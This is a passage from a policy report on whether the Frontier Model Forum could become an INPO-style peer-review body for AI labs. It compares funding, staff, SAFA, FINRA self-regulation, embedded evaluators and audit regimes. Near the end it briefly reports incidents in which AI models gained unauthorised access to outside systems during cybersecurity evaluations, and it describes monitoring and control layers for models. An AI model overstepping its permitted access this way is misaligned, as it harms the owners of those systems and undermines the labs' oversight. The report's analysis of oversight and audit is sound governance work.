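The same return shows gaps in governance that are normal in a new organisation but would be worrying in an inspectorate. The Forum had a conflict-of-interest policy that required directors to sign an annual statement, but it had no whistleblower policy and no independent audit of its accounts. It may have adopted both since. A review institute would certainly need a whistleblower policy, because its staff must be able to object if they think the board has softened a finding against a member.

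### The advisory board

In July 2023 the founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised to establish an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. They repeated the promise in the same words that October. In May 2024 the Forum's website still listed the advisory board as planned for the coming months, along with a charter and an executive board that the founders had yet to set up.

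By September 2024 the Forum had an operating board and had changed its wording on the advisory board. It now said that a global advisory board of leaders from across AI, including academia and civil society, would inform its work. The Forum's 2026 account of its governance no longer includes that sentence. The annual report does not mention an advisory board, and the Forum's news list does not announce one. The Forum probably never created the board, though it could have had informal advisers without saying so.

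INPO, by contrast, had its advisory council within months of its founding. The difference is limited because the council only advises, but it does show INPO's work to people whose employers INPO does not evaluate. The Forum consults outsiders on particular subjects, such as biosafety, but it doesn't appear to have a standing group of outsiders who look at the organisation as a whole.

### Money and staff

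The Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. In those two years it spent 55–61% of its budget on programmes, 35–42% on administration, and the small remainder on development. The figures appear to exclude the AI Safety Fund, a separate pool of about $12 million for research grants that the Forum now manages.

According to the tax return for the first of these years, membership dues brought in $2,000,000 of the Forum's $2,001,096 in revenue. The Forum spent only $1.03 million, partly because it had no employees for the first few months, and ended the year with net assets of about $975,000. Its spending included about $402,000 on pay and benefits, $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising. No later return seems to be publicly available.

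The Forum does not publish its fees, but the totals fit a flat charge of $500,000 per member, which would have brought in $2 million from four founders in the first year and $3 million from six members in the second. At the end of the first year the Forum was owed exactly $500,000, which could be one member's unpaid fee. INPO's dues average around $5 million per member, ten times as much, though most of its members are far smaller companies than Google or Microsoft. In 2024 INPO's chief executive received more than twice the Forum's revenue for fiscal 2025.

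Money is probably the easiest of the Forum's shortages to fix. Six members could match INPO's operating budget by paying less than $20 million each. The Forum's present budget therefore reflects what the companies have so far asked it to do more than what they could afford.

The number of staff is harder to establish. The Forum hired Meserole in October 2023 and its next employee in March 2024. The return lists one employee, but that count is for calendar year 2023, so it excludes the later hires. In July 2024 the Forum told job seekers it expected to grow its team soon. It does not appear to have published a headcount since.

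INPO's accounts allow a rough guess at the Forum's staff size. INPO spends about 60% of its budget on pay, or around $220,000 per permanent employee. If the Forum had spent the same share of its fiscal 2025 revenue on pay, at the same average, it could have employed about eight people. The true number could be somewhat higher or lower, and AI specialists may well cost more than nuclear ones. Even so, the Forum could hardly staff one full INPO peer review team of 18 to 25 people, let alone several at once.

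Little is public about the staff's backgrounds either, apart from Meserole's. He previously directed work on AI and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Forum introduced him as an expert on technology policy. INPO's first president, by contrast, had commanded a nuclear submarine. A policy expert is a reasonable choice to lead a body that coordinates companies and publishes guidance, but a review institute would also need senior people who had run large training efforts or defended a lab's systems, because the engineers being interviewed would soon stop taking reviewers without that experience seriously.

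The Forum has access to more expertise than it employs. Its workstreams cover biosafety, cyber risks, the security of AI systems and frontier AI frameworks, and member firms take part in its working groups. INPO also relies heavily on its members' employees, so the Forum already has the beginnings of one INPO practice. But sending a biosafety expert to help draft a paper demands much less of a firm than lending an engineer for 18 months or letting a competitor's engineer in to watch a dangerous test.

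### The Forum beside INPO

| | Frontier Model Forum | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Best practices and support for standards; safety science; information sharing | Evaluating plants; sharing operating experience; accrediting training |
| Admission | Three criteria on capability, safety record and willingness to contribute; the board probably decides | Voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs |
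| Duties of members | Take part in workshops and activities; contribute funds for at least three years; meet the published safety criteria | Undergo evaluations; respond to findings with corrective actions; report events by set deadlines; act on the top two levels of event report; pay dues |
| Board | One representative of each member, mostly from policy and public affairs | INPO's chief executive and the chief executives of member companies |
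| Outside advisers | Advisory board promised in 2023; no sign that it exists | Advisory council of 10 to 15 outside members |
| Staff | No published headcount; perhaps about eight on fiscal 2025 revenue | About 305 permanent employees, or roughly 375 with those on loan |
| Annual revenue | $3 million (fiscal 2025) | $118.4 million (2024) |
| Coverage | Six companies; no facilities inspected | 22 members; each plant evaluated about every two years |

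## The case for building a review institute on the Forum

With revenue of $3 million and perhaps eight staff, the Forum could not inspect anyone today, though its members could quickly pay for more people. The case for starting there is that six rival companies already belong to the Forum, have agreed to share sensitive information and use many of the same technical terms, all of which would be harder to buy than extra staff.

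### Who supports the idea

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to turn the Forum into an INPO, so support for the idea is mostly indirect. Simpson and colleagues think voluntary initiatives can reduce AI risks without burdening firms excessively, which is a reason to give the Forum more to do, but not necessarily to have it run inspections.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, treats coordination on safety practices through the Forum as a form of self-regulation. The term is used loosely here, since the Forum has no published way to enforce rules on its members. According to Hatz, researchers who use nuclear power as a model for domestic AI regulation often look to government agencies such as the NRC. This may be why so few have considered INPO.

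There is some interest in labs checking one another, but it comes from outside the Forum. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Fladgate, reports that Elon Musk proposed in September that competing labs test one another's models before release. Musk's lab, xAI, is outside the Forum, and he proposed testing models, not evaluating companies. In *AI #189*, the blogger thezvi mentions a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the grant-maker Survival and Flourishing Fund for helping labs inspect each other. Even the lower figure is more than the Forum's annual revenue.

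The arguments based on membership, information sharing, vocabulary and speed are inferred from the Forum's record. Neither the Forum's staff nor its member firms appear to have offered them as reasons for it to conduct reviews.

### What the Forum says about its future

The founders left the Forum's role fairly open. *Our purpose*, an early Frontier Model Forum web page, refers to "actions" across companies, which could include almost anything, even peer review. But the announcement published by OpenAI and the other founders gave examples like benchmarks, which experts from several companies can produce together without judging any of those companies.

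The Forum's more recent plans are also modest. In the latest annual report, Meserole wrote that collaboration between developers would become even more essential as AI development accelerated. The Forum said it would spend the rest of the AI Safety Fund on narrowly scoped research projects. It also wanted to refine its information sharing over time, in a way that supported collaboration with others working on frontier AI.

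The annual report does not propose reviewing members, and the Forum does not appear to have proposed it anywhere else, though the members may have discussed it privately. The Forum has published a technical report on third-party assessments, so it is interested in outside scrutiny, but describing how others might assess a lab is very different from offering to do it. Anyone who wants to build a review institute on the Forum has to persuade it to review its members.

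### Six competitors in one organisation

The Forum is a legal entity, so it can employ reviewers, sign contracts with members and hold confidential records. This is useful but a weak argument for building on the Forum, because lawyers could set up another non-profit fairly quickly, although getting six competitors to join it would be harder.

The Forum's membership matters because safety is partly a collective problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each lab pays for its own precautions, but a serious accident at one would hurt them all. A lab therefore has a reason to want its rivals inspected, and might accept inspection itself if they did too. An organisation that already includes the rivals is a natural place to make that bargain. American utilities reasoned similarly after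 the Three Mile Island accident.

Trout, however, wants a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major AI developers for catastrophic risks, and he thinks this is unlikely unless policymakers require insurance. He works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research. His account of the problem supports the case for the Forum, but he also describes a race for market share that gives labs a reason to put off costly safety work, so sharing a reputation may not be enough to make them accept inspectors.

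One objection to the argument from membership is that a members' club may admit only those who agree to its rules. The Forum's reviews would not cover xAI or the Chinese developers, and an accident at one of them could still harm the public and discredit the careful labs. Even INPO now has this problem: Camacho reported in April 2026 that several nuclear startups were balking at joining, although every established operator belongs.

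This is a serious limitation, but it applies to any voluntary body. The main alternative is the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). At first, SAFA might cover fewer of the large developers than the Forum, which already includes Meta. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says that Meta and many developers of open-source models will probably fall outside SAFA's first round of assessments.

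But Meta may be comfortable in the Forum because it asks so little of its members. 李 also reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly opposed a White House plan for an AI regulator run jointly by government and industry. If the Forum started sending review teams, Meta might vote against them or leave. The Forum's membership is a good list of companies to invite into a review scheme, but weak evidence that they would all accept.

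Belonging to the Forum also does not protect the labs from competition law. Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier labs can coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Peer reviewers could learn even more about a rival's plans than people at a standards meeting would. A new industry body would face the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer one to the Forum.

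### An agreement to share sensitive information

In March 2025 the Forum's member firms signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. The Forum calls it the first of its kind. The agreement is probably the best evidence that the members trust the Forum with sensitive information, because a company that describes a way around its safeguards could help its rivals embarrass or even attack it.

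A review institute would need the same kind of trust. Its reviewers would see unreleased models, security weaknesses and incident records, and each member would want to know who could read the results. The Forum says it has developed a way to share information responsibly and securely. If that works, the members have already settled some of the confidentiality questions that would otherwise delay the first review.

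However, a company that signs an exchange agreement has not agreed to be inspected. When it reports a vulnerability, it has already found the problem and decided how to describe it, whereas reviewers would choose what to look at themselves. They may find a problem that the company did not know about, or one that it knew about and had not fixed. A lab could be willing to tell its competitors about a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and still refuse to let them interview its security staff.

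The agreement also differs from a peer review in what it covers. Its three categories of information are weaknesses in models, threats to models, and what models can do. None of these clearly includes how the company is run, which a peer review would also cover.

INPO's members knew from the start that it would evaluate them, so it is not an example of information sharing gradually turning into inspection either. The Forum's members would have to agree to evaluation after joining an organisation that had never asked for it. The existing agreement is a reason to expect that talks about reviews could succeed, but the members would still have to negotiate access from the beginning.

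### A vocabulary for review criteria

Reviewers from different companies need to mean the same thing by terms such as "threshold", "safeguard" and "evaluation". Otherwise they will spend much of a visit arguing about definitions, and nobody will be able to compare their findings at one lab with those at another. The Forum has done a good deal of the work of developing shared terms. Its biosafety working group has met every two months with experts from inside and outside the member firms, and the Forum's publications include a taxonomy of biological safety evaluations, a list of the components of a frontier AI framework and a series of technical reports.

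The Forum already offers this work for use in standards. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) responded to a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI. The Forum said it was drawing on its members' expertise and on the consensus developed through its technical reports. A review institute could use the same material to write its criteria.

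But labs that share a vocabulary may still have different standards. Two labs can agree on what a safeguard is while one has much weaker safeguards than the other. They can define a capability threshold in the same words and disagree about whether a model has crossed it. A review standard has to define what is good enough, which is what companies with different products, budgets and appetites for risk are most likely to disagree about.

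The Forum has come closest to such a standard on biological risk. In May 2025 it published a brief on what it called an emerging industry consensus about a core biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's biological capabilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". This is progress because it gives companies a shared point at which to start asking questions. But a reviewer could hardly fault a lab for skipping these measures, since the brief says only that they "may" be required.

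The Forum has also tended to start from what its members already do. Its July 2024 brief on security practices was meant to give a baseline understanding of how firms currently approach frontier AI security. INPO deliberately aims above current practice. If the Forum turned a description of current practice directly into review criteria, most members would pass immediately and learn little. It would do better to keep its definitions and write the requirements separately, with engineers willing to criticise their own companies' practice.

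### Extending the Forum or founding a new body

New organisations take time to become useful. The Forum spent its first few months without staff and took 20 months to get the information-sharing agreement signed. Some of this delay was probably unavoidable, since the companies had to agree on governing documents and learn to work together. A new body would have to repeat some of that work.

SAFA's planners are at this stage now. As of late September they were still discussing who might be its chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, according to 李. They had not settled the membership rules or decided whether SAFA should test models itself, and they had to work out how any testing would fit with that of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. The Forum already has a director, a board and paying members, so it could at least start planning a trial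 review while SAFA was still recruiting.

The Forum has taken on new work before. When the Meridian Institute, which managed the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Forum took over the fund. By November it had awarded more than $5.2 million in grants to 11 recipients. This shows that a small staff can take on unfamiliar work quite quickly, though giving money to researchers did not require any member to accept criticism, as peer review would.

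Changing the Frontier Model Forum's mandate may be harder than writing one for a new body. The legal change may be simple, but the Forum's members fund it and fill its board. A company that joined for workshops and joint papers could reasonably object if the others voted to inspect it. The founders of a new body can put inspection in its founding terms and invite only companies that accept them. A new body can also move quickly if its founders are determined, as INPO's early pilot visits show.

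Google, OpenAI and Anthropic know the Forum well but have still chosen to plan a separate body, which is probably the strongest evidence against building on the Forum. 李 describes SAFA as an attempt to create a body that has more power to get things done and could take part directly in testing and evaluation. The companies evidently did not think the Forum was sufficient as it stands, although they do not seem to have explained publicly why they are not expanding it.

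Politics may also have had a lot to do with their choice. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs first wanted federal oversight. When that effort stalled, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved, according to 李. A new authority with well-known leaders might look more convincing to Washington than a larger Forum, even if it took longer to build. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that creating such organisations might not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions to respond to public concern. The same criticism would apply to the Forum if it announced a review programme but never made any visits.

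SAFA would not necessarily make a peer-review programme at the Forum redundant. Its reported tasks include supporting third-party tests before deployment, setting rules for reporting incidents and certifying independent auditors, but not sending engineers from one lab to examine how another works. The Forum could try such visits with two or three willing members while SAFA wrote standards, and could start before settling every question about enforcement.

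## The case for a new body or outside auditors instead

Three of the Forum's founders are planning SAFA, which would do some of the work that a stronger Forum might otherwise take on. Supporters of outside auditors object to both organisations on the more basic ground that AI developers should not own the body that judges them.

### What SAFA would do

Almost all public knowledge of SAFA comes from people who spoke to The Information in September 2026. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, gives SAFA four tasks:

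- supporting third-party safety tests before developers deploy a model;
- setting rules for reporting incidents;
- turning the labs' earlier voluntary commitments on safety and security into specific standards of practice;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors, both of models and of labs.

The standards of practice could become something like INPO's Performance Objectives and Criteria. An auditor qualified to examine labs could also ask how a company runs its tests and who can stop them, which is close to what INPO's teams ask at a plant. SAFA would certify these auditors but might not employ them.

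The planners want well-known people to run SAFA. They have approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the planners also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. 李 says that Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were also being discussed for senior posts, but that the companies had not formally approached everyone under discussion.

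The working group considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for scientific adviser. Barnes founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Either would bring technical knowledge that the Forum's board seems to lack, but both would have conflicts of interest to manage, since SAFA would certify auditors and METR might well apply.

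SAFA would also decide which models need assessment. 李 reports that Meta and the open-source developers left out of the first round could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear that this would let three leading companies set the conditions for everyone else. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His objection to who writes the rules would apply almost as much to a Forum with six members as to SAFA.

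SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2 December 2026) still listed a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA among the ideas that policymakers and pundits had suggested. The companies could still meet their target of early 2027, but they do not seem to have announced a chief executive, a charter or a list of members.

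### FINRA without the SEC

SAFA's planners modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. Thomas (2026) writes that he proposed a version for AI in April, that Google adopted the structure in June under the name "FARO", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a similar body in July. All three wanted the federal government to supervise such a body.

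FINRA has much more power than most industry associations. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses people who work in securities and funds itself through members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026) notes that FINRA and its predecessors could also inspect, investigate and expel firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government regulator, supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over the most consequential decisions.

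Federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. INPO has no comparable legal power.

| | FINRA | INPO | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | Private association | Private body |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms that deal with the public | Voluntary, though every utility with a nuclear plant belongs | Undecided |
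| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No fines; insurance and pressure from other chief executives | Not announced |
| Government's role | The SEC supervises FINRA itself | The NRC regulates the plants and accepts INPO's training accreditation | No oversight planned |
| Main work | Making and enforcing rules | Evaluating plants, sharing operating experience, accrediting training | Setting standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |

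The companies now plan to copy FINRA, but without the government supervision that the original proponents wanted. Stan reports that the draft executive order for a supervised body failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, while 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both could be true, since opposition from prominent executives can weaken an administration's support for a plan.

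An article in Lawfare recommends federally supervised self-regulation as an answer to the collective action problem among AI developers, who can each gain by taking less care than their rivals. Self-regulation helps much more with this problem when the law requires every developer to join, because the developer most tempted to take less care can stay out of a private body or leave it.

INPO shows that a private body can strongly influence its members without FINRA's legal powers. But a nuclear utility that ignored INPO would still have to satisfy the NRC, which licenses its plant. AI developers face no such steady oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Such pressure can be strong while it lasts, but a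 review institute could hardly plan around it.

Some critics think even a supervised self-regulator would not be enough. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from the history of finance that such organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. Both positions leave room for peer review, since INPO has worked alongside a public regulator from the start, but they count against treating SAFA or the Forum as a substitute for a public regulator.

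### Why the founders did not use the Forum

The companies reportedly want SAFA to have more power than the Forum and perhaps to test models itself. Their reasons for not changing the Forum instead can only be inferred.

One possible reason to create a new body is that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have only half the seats on the Forum's board. ETV Bharat reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Meta's director would therefore probably oppose turning the Forum into a standards authority, and the three companies can avoid that argument by creating a separate organization.

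But they might have won the argument. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, praised Hassabis's proposal and that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, has said "there is no path forward without regulation". Microsoft could have supplied a fourth vote. The founders may have preferred a small group that already agreed over a larger one with a reluctant minority, which is understandable but gives up some coverage.

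Money is a less convincing explanation. Hassabis wrote that funding "would need to be substantial" to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. The Forum's $3 million a year is far too little for that, but the companies could have given the Forum whatever they now intend to give SAFA.

They may also want a body that looks independent. The Forum's directors all work for its members, so politicians might take SAFA more seriously if a former White House official or secretary of state led it. Such a leader would not make SAFA independent, however, if the same three companies still paid for it and chose its board.

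### The choice the utilities made in 1979

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities also could have asked either of two existing organisations to inspect plants, but they founded INPO instead. One was their trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, which included companies that built and supplied reactors. The other was the Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities funded jointly and which had a Nuclear Safety Analysis Center that studied the accident.

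INPO's chairman, William Lee, told the NRC that utilities needed to help one another focus on safety, not just on compliance. The Kemeny Commission wanted the industry to arrange independent evaluations and suggested that the new institute might be suitable for this.

These statements only partly explain why the older bodies could not have done the job, but the likely reasons are fairly clear. A research centre can work out why a valve failed without criticising the chief executive who pays for its work, but inspecting management often means criticising the chief executive directly. A trade association has a worse problem, because it defends the industry in public and would find it awkward to tell a member privately that its plant was badly run.

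The Frontier Model Forum resembles both older bodies, since it publishes technical work as a research centre would and has the legal form of a business league. The 1979 precedent therefore favours a separate organisation for inspections. It also suggests that the Forum could keep its present work, since INPO did not replace the trade association or the research centre when it opened.

SAFA is not clearly equivalent to INPO, though. Its planners have copied the decision to create a new body, but so far they have not committed to evaluating how members operate, which was the function that justified a new body in 1979.

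### Rivals as judges

A new industry body would still leave developers judging one another. Suppose an engineer from Google inspects OpenAI and recommends that it delay a model. Google may gain customers from the delay, so OpenAI has reason to doubt the recommendation even if the engineer is honest. If OpenAI's engineers are due to inspect Google the following year, both teams also have a reason to be lenient. The inspectors will also learn things about a competitor's unreleased models that they cannot forget when they return to their own company.

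The utilities had less of this problem. In 1979 they mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a bad evaluation of one plant did not win customers for the company that had lent an evaluator. AI labs sell similar products to the same customers. Competition law is another difficulty.

An outside auditor with no model to sell avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it may have others, especially if the lab chooses it, pays it and decides what it can see. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), an assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found in December 2025 that more companies had commissioned outside evaluations but that these were "far from independent". The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked genuinely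 independent audits and clear decision authority.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are the most ambitious form of outside scrutiny that the labs have accepted so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a third-party team ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

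Amodei compares this arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. The NRC similarly stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants. INPO also sends teams to those plants, because someone who works at one site every day may get used to its habits, while a visiting team can compare them with practice elsewhere.

Anthropic has begun to carry out the pledge. Its chief executive reported in November that it was working with embedded evaluators (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The team consists of six external researchers with access to internal systems and safety practices, according to an opinion article in the Korea Times, *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026).

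If the six people work full time, they provide roughly 300 person-weeks of scrutiny a year. Around 2010, an INPO evaluation occupied a team of about 20 for five or six weeks, or 100 to 120 person-weeks, and a plant had one about every two years. Anthropic may now get more time from outside reviewers than a nuclear plant gets from an INPO evaluation, although it is a much larger and faster-changing organisation than a single plant.

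An outside group, METR, had already done a more limited review at Anthropic in 2025, when it assessed the company's report on the risks from its models. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR rightly tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on evidence the public could not see. But Anthropic still decided what to provide. Continuous access should make it harder for a company to leave out something important, if the evaluators can choose where to look.

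The Korea Times reports that Anthropic also plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which will contribute another $1 billion, to expand the capacity for independent assessments of AI. If spent evenly, that would be $400 million a year, more than three times INPO's budget. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to keep outside assessment small, but an assessor that depends on Anthropic's money would have to work hard to show its independence.

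These arrangements still leave useful work for the Forum. A team inside Anthropic can learn a great deal about Anthropic but cannot tell whether OpenAI handles the same problem better. If the team finds a weakness in the way Anthropic isolates a dangerous test, confidentiality may stop it from warning the other labs. The Forum could help the evaluators at different labs agree on common criteria and on which lessons they can share, without needing to see everything they see.

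An embedded team also depends on the company's continued consent, at least for now. Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators at frontier companies, along with tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. He argues that the public could be at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The same argument applies to a voluntary review programme at the Forum.

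David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture". He said that large labs could absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use. That is a reasonable objection to applying the same audits to everyone, but a weaker one to auditing only the few companies that train frontier models, all of which can afford them.

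### Audits under law and under the White House accord

Illinois has gone further than voluntary access. Its law, SB 315, introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide to the new requirements from the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Forum would still have the job of comparing daily practice across labs, since a developer can comply with the law and still run its tests less carefully than its rivals.

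The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would rely on verification organisations to check developers. According to Tam's guide, no federal proposal for mandatory audits had become law by late November 2026. The Forum would be a poor verification organisation because the companies under review control it. It could still help write the technical methods that verifiers use, as long as someone other than its members decided whether those methods were strict enough.

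The White House Accord on Super Intelligence will have effects sooner. President Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board.

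When the companies met administration officials on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company will also aim to have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have settled the standards for the controls being audited.

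Those auditors will have a fairly narrow question to answer. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which says they will assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Because the company decides what is intended, an auditor could confirm that a weak alarm works as designed even if another lab would consider it inadequate.

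Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. Instead, the companies have promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. That work is probably the clearest opening for the Forum, whose mandate already covers best practices and support for standards. SAFA may want the same job, but the Forum is already operating, and the first deadlines fall before SAFA is likely to be operating.

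However, the Forum's members and the accord's signatories only partly overlap. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI are in both groups. Amazon and Microsoft are Forum members that did not sign, and Nvidia and xAI are signatories from outside the Forum. The Forum would have to invite non-member signatories to its meetings or admit them as members.

One clear advantage of the accord over both industry bodies is that outside audits could reach Meta and xAI, two important developers that a peer-review scheme might struggle to include. Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards, but he called the accord "a significant positive step" and seems willing to accept an outside auditor for Meta's own controls. xAI has made the same commitment without joining the Forum.

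### What an auditor may not know

Independent auditors can still miss problems. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even a careful auditor who uses last year's checklist may never ask about a new way of training or running agents. Engineers at another lab are more likely to know what has changed, because they have probably dealt with it themselves.

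INPO brings in serving industry staff partly because a control-room supervisor from another plant can notice that a crew is following its procedures without really understanding them. The AI equivalent might be an engineer who runs cyber tests at one lab and visits another. The Korea Times describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Engineers who had investigated those incidents could ask OpenAI useful questions about the test from which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

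An external partner was running the evaluations in which Anthropic's models got out. The partner may not have been to blame, but the incidents show that using outside evaluators does not by itself make dangerous tests safe. A review institute would need to examine how outside evaluators work with the labs as well as how the labs work on their own.

Auditors can narrow the gap between their knowledge and the labs' by hiring former lab employees, and evaluators embedded in a lab will learn on the job. But former employees' knowledge will quickly become outdated, and an embedded team may know only one company well. Working engineers from several labs would know more about current practice, but they would still have conflicts of interest.

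When INPO accredits training, industry staff help with the visits, but a board with an outside majority decides. AI auditors could adopt a similar compromise by borrowing engineers from other labs for particular questions and making the final judgement themselves. The Forum could recruit those engineers from its members and arrange the terms on which labs lend them, even if SAFA certified the auditors and the Forum never graded a lab.

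## How near the labs are to evaluating one another and accrediting training

Engineers on loan from other labs could review a developer only if they had an agreed standard, as INPO's teams have in the Performance Objectives and Criteria. The Forum's publications are the obvious starting point for an AI standard because they draw on discussions among competing developers. But the Forum has written a good deal about testing models and very little about judging a lab, and it has no training programme. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025 by testing each other's models, but they did not examine each other as organisations.

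### What the Forum has published

By 10 September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had listed 30 publications on its website, not counting news items. Most are issue briefs, short papers on a single subject.

| Type | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue briefs (18) | Red teaming (Oct 2023); measuring training compute (May); early best practices for evaluations, foundational security practices (July); components of safety frameworks, AI for cyber defence (Nov); two taxonomies of safety evaluations (Dec) | Thresholds for safety frameworks (Feb); reporting tiers for biological evaluations (March); biosafety thresholds (May); safeguards against biological misuse (July) | Monitoring models' chains of thought (Jan); adversarial distillation (Feb); incidents and information sharing (May); security of AI agents (June); multilingual evaluations, agents and biological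 tools (July) |
| Technical reports (5) | None | Capability assessments (April); risk taxonomy and thresholds, mitigations (June); third-party assessments (Aug) | Managing advanced cyber risks (Feb) |
| Research updates (1) | None | None | Frontier AI and nuclear security (Jan) |
| Comments to US officials (5) | Two (Sept, Dec 2024) | Two (March, Sept) | One (March) |
| Testimony to Congress (1) | None | None | One (June) |

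The Forum published as much in just over eight months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Eight of its 18 briefs are openly provisional, with "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles.

Some of the papers were not meant to set a standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, for example, aims to raise awareness of how attackers can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. This helps security teams but gives reviewers little to check.

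The Forum's workstream on frontier AI frameworks is the part of its work that deals most closely with members' own policies. The *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page commits the Forum to publishing what it learns, for instance about how often to assess a model's capabilities. The Forum could do this without visiting members to see how their frameworks work in practice.

### Using the publications in a review

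A reviewer needs to know what a lab should achieve and what evidence would show that it has done so. The reviewer must also be able to conclude that the lab has failed.

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2024 brief, *Foundational Security Practices*, comes closest to a usable standard. The Forum recommends that labs encrypt stored model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a strong standard such as AES-256, and protect data in transit with TLS 1.2 or later, the protocol that secures most web traffic. It also recommends that security-critical tasks require two or more administrators acting together. A reviewer could check each of these fairly quickly and tell a lab if it had fallen short.

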